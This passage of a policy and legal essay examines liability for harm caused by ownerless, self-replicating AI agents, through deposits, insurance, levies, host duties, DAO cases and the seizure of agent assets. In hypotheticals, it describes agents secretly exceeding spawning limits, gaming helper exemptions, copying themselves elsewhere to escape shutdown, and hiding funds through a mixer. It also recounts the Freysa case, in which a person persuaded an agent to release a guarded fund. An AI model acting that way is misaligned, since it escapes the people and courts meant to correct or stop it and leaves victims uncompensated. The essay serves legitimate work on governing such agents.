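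Companies can also avoid the cost of plugging old wells by selling them. A campaigner quoted in Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* describes wells passing to smaller and smaller companies, some of which go out of business without plugging them. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes one such company, Remnant, which arrived in New Mexico's oil fields in 2015 and was bankrupt within four years, leaving 401 wells. An agent's owner could likewise transfer it to a company with no money shortly before it caused harm. The old owner's deposit should therefore stay in place until the new owner has paid one.

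### Nuclear plants and polluted land

American nuclear plants have a stricter system. An operator typically builds up a decommissioning fund in a trust outside its control, so creditors cannot easily take the money if the operator goes bankrupt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a minimum amount. Operators report on the fund at least every two years and must make up any shortfall. When Entergy sold the closed Vermont Yankee plant to the demolition firm NorthStar in 2019, the fund went with the plant. If A had come with such a fund, Firm F would have taken over both in 2030.

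This works largely because regulators know where every reactor is and must approve any change of owner. The cost of dismantling a reactor is also easier to predict than the harm an agent might do to strangers.

The Superfund programme, which Congress created in 1980, deals with polluted land whose polluters may no longer exist. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can usually make any one of the responsible companies pay for the whole clean-up. The part of the cost attributed to bankrupt or dissolved companies is called the orphan share. Under a 1996 policy, the EPA can compensate companies that agree to do the work, up to the smallest of three amounts: the orphan share, a quarter of the clean-up cost, or the sum of the agency's past costs and future supervision costs.

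Suppose three companies each caused a third of the pollution at a site, one has dissolved, and the clean-up costs $10 million. The orphan share is about $3.3 million, and a quarter of the clean-up cost is $2.5 million. If the EPA's own costs come to $1.5 million, that is the most it can forgive. The two surviving companies pay the full $10 million, including the dissolved company's share.

When no polluter can pay, the programme relies on a trust fund that Congress originally financed mainly with taxes on oil and chemicals. Congress let those taxes lapse at the end of 1995, the fund ran down, and general taxpayers paid most of the cost until Congress restored the taxes in 2021 and 2022. A fund for harm by ownerless agents would face the same political risk and might have to last longer than the companies that first paid into it.

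### How reproduction changes the deposit

A deposit for an agent that can create other agents, unlike one for an oil well, has to cover the agent's descendants too, so the amount depends on how many there will be.

Suppose each agent creates m others on average over its life. The founder then has m children on average, m² grandchildren, m³ great-grandchildren and so on. If m is below 1, the expected size of the lineage, including the founder, is

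1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

If m is 1 or more, the terms never shrink, so the total is infinite. The table uses $5,000 as the expected loss that each agent causes over its life.

| Average number of agents each one creates (m) | Expected size of lineage | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $5,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 0.8 | 5 | $25,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | $100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | $500,000 |
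| 1 or more | No finite value | No fixed deposit is enough |

The calculation assumes that all the agents are alike and independent, that m and the expected loss stay constant across generations, that nothing else limits the lineage's growth, and that the deposit earns no interest. If a generation lasted a year and the deposit earned 3% a year, a fixed deposit could work as long as m stayed below 1.03. Interest would make almost no difference for agents that reproduce every few weeks.

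A small error in m matters a great deal when m is close to 1. If a regulator sets the deposit assuming m = 0.8 and m is actually 0.95, the deposit covers only a quarter of the expected loss. It would also be hard to estimate m from past lineages. Of Spore.fun's 14 agents, 13 were created by another agent, an average of 0.93 creations per agent. But any lineage that has ended gives an average below 1, because other agents in the lineage created every member except the founder. The true m could have been higher if traders and a falling market cut the lineage short.

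Lineages also vary widely in size. If the number of agents each agent creates follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of independent random events) with m = 0.95, then 39% of lineages consist of the founder alone. The standard deviation of lineage size is about 87 agents, more than four times the average of 20.

A deposit that covers the expected loss may not cover an actual one. An expected loss of $5,000 could mean that each agent has a 1 in 180 chance of causing a $900,000 loss. In that case, a $25,000 deposit would pay less than 3% of the loss. A common pool could pay much more of it. A thousand lineages with m = 0.8 would pay in $25 million and cause about 28 such losses, totaling about $25 million. The pool would still need a reserve because losses would exceed the average in many periods, and the reserve would have to be much larger if the agents shared a model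 with a common fault.

A limit on spawning makes a fixed deposit possible again. If the lineage can never exceed 13 agents, $65,000 covers the expected loss whatever m is. But the limit has to be enforceable, because an agent that can secretly exceed it once can probably do so again.

### Four ways to collect the money

The originator could pay a single deposit at the start, or somebody could pay a smaller one each time an agent creates another. The law could instead require insurance, or put a levy on the companies that supply models and computing power.

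| Method | Who collects | Who monitors once the originator has gone | How people or agents could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deposit | The official register, before the first agent starts | Nobody, unless the register has staff for it | Understate how many agents the first one will create |
| Deposit at each creation | The register, before it lists the new agent | Hosts and payment services that check for proof of payment | Pass off an independent agent as a temporary helper |
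| Compulsory insurance | A private insurer, usually every year | The insurer, while somebody pays the premium | Let the policy lapse, forge a certificate or hide new agents |
| Industry levy | The tax authority | The staff of the fund, if they can investigate | Run downloaded models on private or foreign machines |

Requiring a deposit each time an agent is created fits reproduction best, because the money grows with the lineage and nobody has to guess m. Mara's four agents would have paid $20,000 in total. The deposit would also discourage spawning. If B expected D to earn $4,000 over its life, a $5,000 charge would make D a bad investment, which is the right result if D's expected harm is $5,000.

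But $5,000 would be absurd for a helper that spends two minutes searching files. Helpers that have no wallet and stop when their task ends should be exempt, and the parent's payment should cover their risk. An agent could exploit this exemption by restarting the same helper every two minutes and saving its memory in between, so the rule should depend on whether money and memory persist, not on session length.

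Part of the payment could be refunded when an agent shuts down. That would have given Mara's heirs a reason to look for C and D after her death. The register should hold the refund for a year or two in case a copy of the agent is running elsewhere.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Compulsory insurance depends on insurers being willing to sell it, and many are cautious. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer can add them to a business's general liability policy to avoid paying for injuries or property damage that generative AI causes. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. Not every policy has these exclusions, and a business may still be covered by an older policy that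 does not mention AI.

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover in 2025 for AI systems that perform worse than expected. The start-up AIUC audits agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for companies whose agents pass. These audits could give insurers the information that Shavell's argument requires, but insurers may learn little from one audit about a lineage whose agents change models and write each other's instructions.

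Insurers worry most about many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses together. A pool of deposits would also be vulnerable to simultaneous losses.

An ordinary liability policy would not help the stranger either. It pays what the insured person or company legally owes, and by 2034 Mara was dead and her company had dissolved. Any policy the company had bought in 2027 would probably have lapsed by 2030. Compulsory insurance for agents would need to let victims claim directly from the insurer whether or not anyone was liable. It would also need to require hosts or payment services to cut off an agent whose cover had lapsed, since otherwise D could stop paying the premium and keep operating.

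A strict insurance requirement might currently ban independent agents in effect for everyone except large companies. That might be acceptable for agents that hold their own money and create other agents, and the results in Texas suggest that moving risky work to richer firms can reduce harm.

### A levy for the losses that remain

Some agents will operate without any deposit or insurance, and their victims will have nobody to claim from. Uninsured and untraceable drivers have long caused the same problem. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates their victims. Motor insurers fund the bureau and pass the cost on to drivers who buy insurance.

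Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers similar no-fault funds for harm by AI agents, which would pay victims without finding somebody to blame. One model is the American compensation programme for vaccine injuries, which has paid out more than $4 billion. Haykel sees three obstacles. Nobody has enough data on agents' accidents to set contributions, the safest developers may stay out if joining is voluntary, and developers may become careless if the fund pays for their mistakes. He suggests collecting incident reports and starting with a narrow trial, such as one covering unauthorised transactions by financial agents.

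A compulsory levy solves the second problem and makes the first less serious, because the government can adjust the rate as claims come in. A charge of 0.1% on $100 billion of spending on models and computing would raise $100 million, enough to cover 111 losses the size of the stranger's. Nuclear operators pay most of their contribution after an accident. If it costs more than the $500 million of insurance that each site normally carries, every operator has to contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. This avoids guessing the risk in advance, but it works only if the companies still exist and can pay.

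The levy does little to make any particular agent safer, since a careful developer pays the same rate as a careless one. The US fund for oil spills reduces this problem by paying victims when the polluter can't or won't, then trying to recover the money from the polluter. A fund for agents could likewise pay the stranger $900,000 and take over the claim to D's $60,000 and, if the law allowed it, C's $300,000. If it recovered both sums, contributors to the levy would bear the remaining $540,000.

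Such a fund would also have to decide which ownerless agents to look for. Raimi and Cilento estimate that plugging the wells they studied cost about $145 million and produced only $30 million to $40 million in benefits, though they warn that their data are limited. They think the programme would do much better if it started with the wells that leak the most. For agents, that would mean starting with those that have already caused a loss or are quickly creating other agents, and leaving alone the many that will soon run out of money.

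## Liability of hosts, funders and others who keep ownerless agents running

Paying the stranger $900,000 from a public fund would not stop D from trading. D can trade only because businesses sell it computing, access to a model and payment services, and those businesses still exist in 2034. Some writers would therefore focus less on who or what created an agent and put responsibility on whoever keeps it running or profits from it now.

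*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic study of agents that act for people on online platforms, suggests that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. Mara cannot be that party in D's case. The duty that Ayres and Balkin put on people who offer AI programs to others would be hard to apply to D's host, which rents out a computer and does not offer D to anybody. Profit alone is a weak reason for liability, because a host that earns $600 a year from D's server gains very little compared with a $900,000 loss.

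### What an agent needs and who can take it away

| What D needs | Who can withdraw it | How D might manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | The cloud company or the machine's owner | Rent another machine and copy itself there |
| A model | The company that operates the model | Run a downloadable model on its own server |
| Payments | An exchange, a payment company or a stablecoin issuer | Hold bitcoin, which has no issuer |
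| A web address | The registrar that sold the name | Buy another name elsewhere |
| Market data | The data service | Switch to a rival |
| Customers | The websites and apps where they find D | Deal with them directly |

A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for ordinary money, usually one dollar. The main issuers can freeze tokens in any wallet. Hu and Fangting compare such measures to quarantining an invasive species that nobody can eradicate.

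Most of these services have substitutes, so one provider's refusal may achieve little. Several providers refusing at once could achieve much more, especially if they did so before D had copied itself.

Hu and Rong doubt that any of these businesses can be held responsible. They trace an agent's support from undersea cables up through internet protocols, the blockchain, the computing market and sealed hardware to the agent itself. At each level they find somebody with a legitimate reason not to answer for what happens above. For example, a cable company cannot read encrypted traffic, and the owner of a sealed machine cannot see which program it is running.

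This is a good argument against expecting hosts to discover harmful agents by themselves, but it is less persuasive once a victim has complained. A machine's owner who cannot read D's code can still end a rental that a court identifies by account number. The cable company could stop D only by cutting off many other people, so it makes sense to put a duty on the server's host but not on the cable company.

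### Cost, privacy and over-blocking

A duty on hosts is practical because hosts are easier to find than a dead originator's associates and can often stop an agent in minutes. It would also give them more reason to spend money on prevention, since they have little at present. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents that buy and sell, warns that without clear liability no single party has enough incentive to invest in comprehensive security.

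The cost of checking customers would burden small hosts most, and might push business towards a few large cloud companies. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by exempting short-lived helper agents and focusing on accounts that run unattended and pay from their own wallets.

Privacy is a harder problem for rules that require hosts to identify their customers. A journalist or a dissident may have good reasons to rent a server anonymously, and a database of customers' passports would attract thieves. An independent certifier could instead confirm that a living person is responsible for an account and reveal the name only under a court order. The host would then have no identity records to leak, but the certifier's records could still be leaked.

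The most serious objection to making hosts liable is that they would close harmless accounts to be safe. Suppose a host's anonymous customers each pay $600 a year, and one in a hundred is an ownerless agent with a 10% yearly chance of causing a $900,000 loss. If the host had to pay for every loss, it would expect to pay $900 a year per anonymous customer, more than the $600 it collects. If a $20 check could reliably identify the ownerless agents, the host would buy it. Without one, it would do better to turn away all its anonymous customers, 99% of whom are harmless.

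*Delegation Rights* offers a partial answer by proposing that platforms also be liable for wrongful exclusion. They would be liable for arbitrary refusals and for failing to provide logged reasons. The answer is only partial because it relies on a person to complain when a host wrongly cuts off their agent, and D has nobody to complain for it.

### Notice, customer checks or strict liability

| Rule | What the host must do | Does it pay for D's loss in 2034? | Would it pay for a later loss? |
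|---|---|---|---|
| Liability on notice | Act on a credible complaint | No | Yes, if it ignored the stranger |
| Duty to know the customer | Confirm that a living person or existing organisation answers for the account | Only if a proper check would have stopped D | Yes, on the same condition |
| Strict liability | Pay for harm, however careful it was | Yes | Yes |

Liability on notice is the easiest to introduce, because hosts already follow similar rules for illegal content. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal material it stores unless it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. American law gives less help to victims of other kinds of harm. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for an Islamic State attack, since they had given the group the same services as everyone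 else. D's host could make the same argument about the first loss. A specific warning about D would weaken that argument, but a statute would be safer than relying on a court to reject it.

False complaints are a danger too, because a trader could use them to shut down a rival's agent. American copyright law lets a user dispute a takedown by signing a statement under penalty of perjury and consenting to the jurisdiction of a federal court. If the law let hosts suspend an agent when no living person signed such a statement within a week, most owners could save their agents, but D could not lawfully save itself. Agents that people urgently depend on would need a longer period.

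A duty to know the customer could prevent the first loss. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes checking the identity of customers whose computing use exceeds a set threshold and logging that use. The proposal is meant for companies that train powerful models, but D could run on an ordinary rented server far below any such threshold. A rule for ownerless agents would therefore have to depend on how an account operates rather than how much computing it uses.

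It is also unclear whom a host or payment company should check. *SoK* points out that identity rules in finance assume a human account holder, and it is hard to say who the customer is when an agent controls the wallet. If B opened D's account in 2028 using the details of Mara's company, a single check at the start would have found a real company. The host would have needed to check again after the company dissolved in 2030. Arbel and colleagues would reinforce such checks by making businesses jointly liable with any agent whose credentials they fail to verify.

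Under strict liability, a solvent host would fully compensate a third party harmed by an ownerless agent. But the owner of a single cheap machine would become an insurer for other people's software, and the hosts most likely to remain would be those with too little money to be worth suing.

A combination of rules seems best. Every host should have to act on notice, and hosts that rent to self-funding agents should also have to confirm once a year that a living person answers for each agent. Strict liability would be fair for a business that advertises hosting nobody can shut down, because the feature it sells makes harm hard to stop.

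### Tornado Cash and property that nobody can own

Tornado Cash, the subject of the leading American case on software without an owner, is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Many users pay the same amount, such as 100 ether, into a pool. Each can later use a secret password to withdraw that amount to a different wallet, which breaks the visible link between the two wallets.

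The developers could change the pools at first. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, which permanently removed anyone's ability to control at least twenty programs. These programs resemble an agent whose originator has lost the keys, except that they follow fixed rules and make no plans.

North Korean hackers used the Tornado Cash service to launder stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted the service, which forbade Americans to deal with it. Six users sued, including one who had used it to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers.

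The users won on appeal in November 2024. Willett (2024), writing for the court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, held that the sanctions statute covers only property in which a foreign person or country has an interest, and that property must be "capable of being owned". The unchangeable programs could not be owned, because nobody could alter them, remove them or stop others from using them. Even the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. The Treasury argued that its rules define property to include contracts and services of any kind, but the court held that the programs were neither, and would have to be ownable even if they were. The lower court had compared the programs to a vending machine, but according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the appeal court answered that a vending machine has an owner.

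The decision is narrower than it sounds. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* explains that the court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity that OFAC could sanction. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the court's reasoning also does not seem to protect an organisation that keeps some control of its network. The decision would do little to help C and D, because their hosts can delete their software and people can certainly own the money in their wallets. The argument would be stronger for an agent built entirely from unchangeable blockchain programs.

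Like the European rules on defective products, the ruling gives developers a reason to give up control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that making a program upgradable may expose it to sanctions. The judges said Congress could update the 1977 statute.

The Treasury did not appeal. It told the trial court that it had removed Tornado Cash from the blacklist on 21 March 2025, and argued that this ended the dispute (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2025). The users wanted a judgment to prevent the Treasury from reversing the removal, and the trial judge gave them one in April.

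The sanctions showed, while they lasted, how effective pressure on surrounding businesses can be. Circle, which issues a large stablecoin, froze tokens held at the listed addresses. In late 2022, businesses that declined to process sanctioned transactions were assembling most new Ethereum blocks. These businesses were selectively censoring programs in practice, although Hu and Rong write that the people who process a blockchain's transactions cannot do this without breaking its rules. Their refusals mostly just delayed the transactions, because a transaction needs only one willing processor.

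### The developers who gave up control

Tornado Cash's developers were prosecuted despite the ceremony of 2020. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Prosecutors had emphasised the parts of Tornado Cash that Storm and his colleagues still ran, such as the website.

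Prosecutors want to try Storm again on the undecided charges, and The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge has set the retrial for 26 April 2027. She has yet to rule on a motion to acquit him. His existing conviction carries up to five years in prison. A second developer, Roman Semenov, remained on the sanctions list after Tornado Cash came off it, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. A Dutch court convicted a third, Alexey Pertsev, in 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years, reasoning that the software worked as he and his colleagues had designed it to. He appealed.

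The DeFi Education Fund, which lobbies for decentralised finance, argues that Storm's conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code other people misuse. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that members of Congress introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect developers from prosecution. The Fund's objection is strong when someone is punished merely for publishing code, but much weaker when that person keeps running a service and earning money from it. In either case, only a living person can be prosecuted, so the threat of prosecution could deter someone like Mara in future, but Mara herself could not be prosecuted after 2029.

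### Voters and investors in leaderless organisations

An agent with no owner may still have backers who vote on what it does. Two California cases about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) suggest when those backers might be liable.

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a company whose software let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. In 2021 they transferred control to a group of token holders, later named Ooki DAO, and told their followers that this would help protect the business from regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such bets in the United States, settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 in September 2022 and sued the DAO the same day. The CFTC had no address for the DAO, so it submitted the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum.

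The judge accepted this and held that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association. Industry groups argued against the method of service, but nobody appeared for the DAO itself. In June 2023 the court entered a default judgment, banned the DAO from trading, and ordered it to pay $643,542 and take down its website.

That judgment still stands, but it binds the DAO and names no individual voter, so whether each voter owes the money remains open. The CFTC had defined the DAO's members as token holders who had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, objecting that this definition could punish people for voting on matters unrelated to any offence and discourage them from taking part in governance.

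In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Andrew Samuels sued Lido, which pools people's ether and earns fees by using it to help run the Ethereum network. He had bought Lido's tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss, and he claimed that Lido should have registered them as securities. He also sued four investment firms, alleging that they were Lido's partners.

In November 2024 the judge let most of the case proceed. A company called Dolphin had appeared to prevent a default judgment and argued that Lido was just autonomous software. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* explains that the court found Samuels had plausibly described an entity run by people, which could be a general partnership under California law. The court also found that he had adequately alleged that Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly were partners because they took part in its management. The judge dismissed the claims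 against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged that it took part in governance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025).

The ruling assumed that Samuels's allegations were true and left the evidence for later. No final judgment appears to have followed. The decision concerned firms that allegedly helped to manage the business, so critics overstated it when they told DL News that even posting in a forum could now make somebody liable. However, it is unclear how much involvement is enough to create liability.

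A negligence claim is closer to the position of a stranger harmed by an ownerless agent. Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The "DAO Jungle" Chronicles* compares the Lido case with a 2023 ruling on bZx DAO, which was later called Ooki. Customers who lost money in a hack had sued over the DAO's poor security, and the judge let them proceed on the theory that it was a partnership.

Each general partner is liable for all of a partnership's debts. Suppose D had issued a token, as Spore.fun's agents did, and three investors had voted on its trading strategy and shared its profits. If a court treated them as partners and held the partnership liable, the stranger could collect $60,000 from D's wallet and the remaining $840,000 from any one of the investors. Someone who bought the token but never voted would probably lose only the purchase price.

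This creates a bad incentive, because backers can avoid liability by paying no attention to the agent. A fairer rule would make passive backers return any profits they received from it. Anyone who gave D money after learning of the first loss should face greater liability, since D might have stopped without that money. Neither rule helps if D never had investors, and nothing in the facts suggests that it did.

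### Arresting the agent or its money

A claimant can also sue a thing. If a ship damages a pier and the ship's owner is out of reach, a court can have an officer arrest the ship. The owner can get it released by providing security. Otherwise the court sells the ship and pays claimants from the proceeds.

Leibo and colleagues, who want a similar action against ownerless agents, describe the ship as a kind of legal person, but *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) says the ship remains an object, though the ruling binds everyone with an interest in it. That reading would let lawmakers allow an action against D's wallet without calling D a person, even in states that forbid AI personhood.

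The stranger cannot bring such an action yet, because American maritime law allows it against ships and cargo, not software. A legislature could create a similar lien on an agent's assets. A maritime lien generally survives a private sale of the ship, so a lien modeled on it could follow D's money into a fork's wallet. D could try to hide where the money went by sending it through Tornado Cash.

Even then, the lien would attach to D's $60,000 and not to C's $300,000, because C did not cause the loss. English law sometimes lets a claimant arrest a "sister ship", another ship owned by the person liable for the claim. C and D descend from the same agent but have no common owner, so the stranger could not rely on this rule by analogy without proving that Mara's dissolved company still had a claim to both wallets.

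Governments can already bring cases against cryptocurrency itself. In civil forfeiture, the United States sues property that it connects to a crime, as in *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*. The government keeps what it wins, though victims can ask for a share. If D stole data to sell, the proceeds might be forfeitable. If D placed lawful orders that set off a fault, its proceeds would not be forfeitable, and neither would C's savings unless they came from some other crime.

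The amount a court can collect from C or D depends on how each holds its money. If the money is in cryptocurrency, winning a case does not give the winner the private key needed to move it. The hacker who held the 69,370 bitcoins agreed to surrender them.

| Form of the money | Who could freeze it | Could the stranger receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| A balance at an exchange | The exchange | Yes, by court order |
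| Stablecoins | The issuer | Possibly, if the issuer can cancel them and issue new ones |
| Bitcoin, with the key on an ordinary server | Whoever copies the key | Yes, if the host preserves the server's memory |
| Bitcoin, with the key in sealed hardware | Nobody | Only if the agent sends it |

Deleting D's account at once could make its $60,000 impossible to recover. A court should therefore first have any issuer or exchange freeze the money without warning, then have the host suspend the server and preserve a copy of its disk and memory.

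An agent with sealed keys might still respond to persuasion. Hu and Rong describe Freysa, an experimental agent that controlled a prize fund and had instructions not to release it. People paid for the chance to change its mind, and in November 2024 one of them persuaded it to release about $47,000. A court could authorise an official to try to persuade D in a similar way, though newer models are likely to be harder to fool.

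### When the hardware is out of reach

Suppose D moves to sealed hardware in a country that ignores foreign courts, downloads a model and keeps its savings in bitcoin. No order against its host will work. A court elsewhere can still bind exchanges, customers and investors in its own territory. Blycha and colleagues also propose that participating businesses refuse any agent that has lost its principal.

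D may keep running long after its income is cut off. If its server and other costs come to $1,200 a month, $60,000 in savings would last 50 months. With the same costs, C could run for nearly 21 years on $300,000. Freezing an agent's savings therefore matters more than driving away its customers, but it is possible only if the agent holds something that a business can freeze.

An agent that runs out of money may not stop permanently, because a supporter could pay to restart it. Legislators could keep a public list of dangerous agents and forbid people to fund them. This ban would apply whether or not anyone could own the agent's software, because it would regulate human conduct. It would not bind a supporter abroad, and if D caused another loss while running there, the victim might be able to claim only from a public fund.
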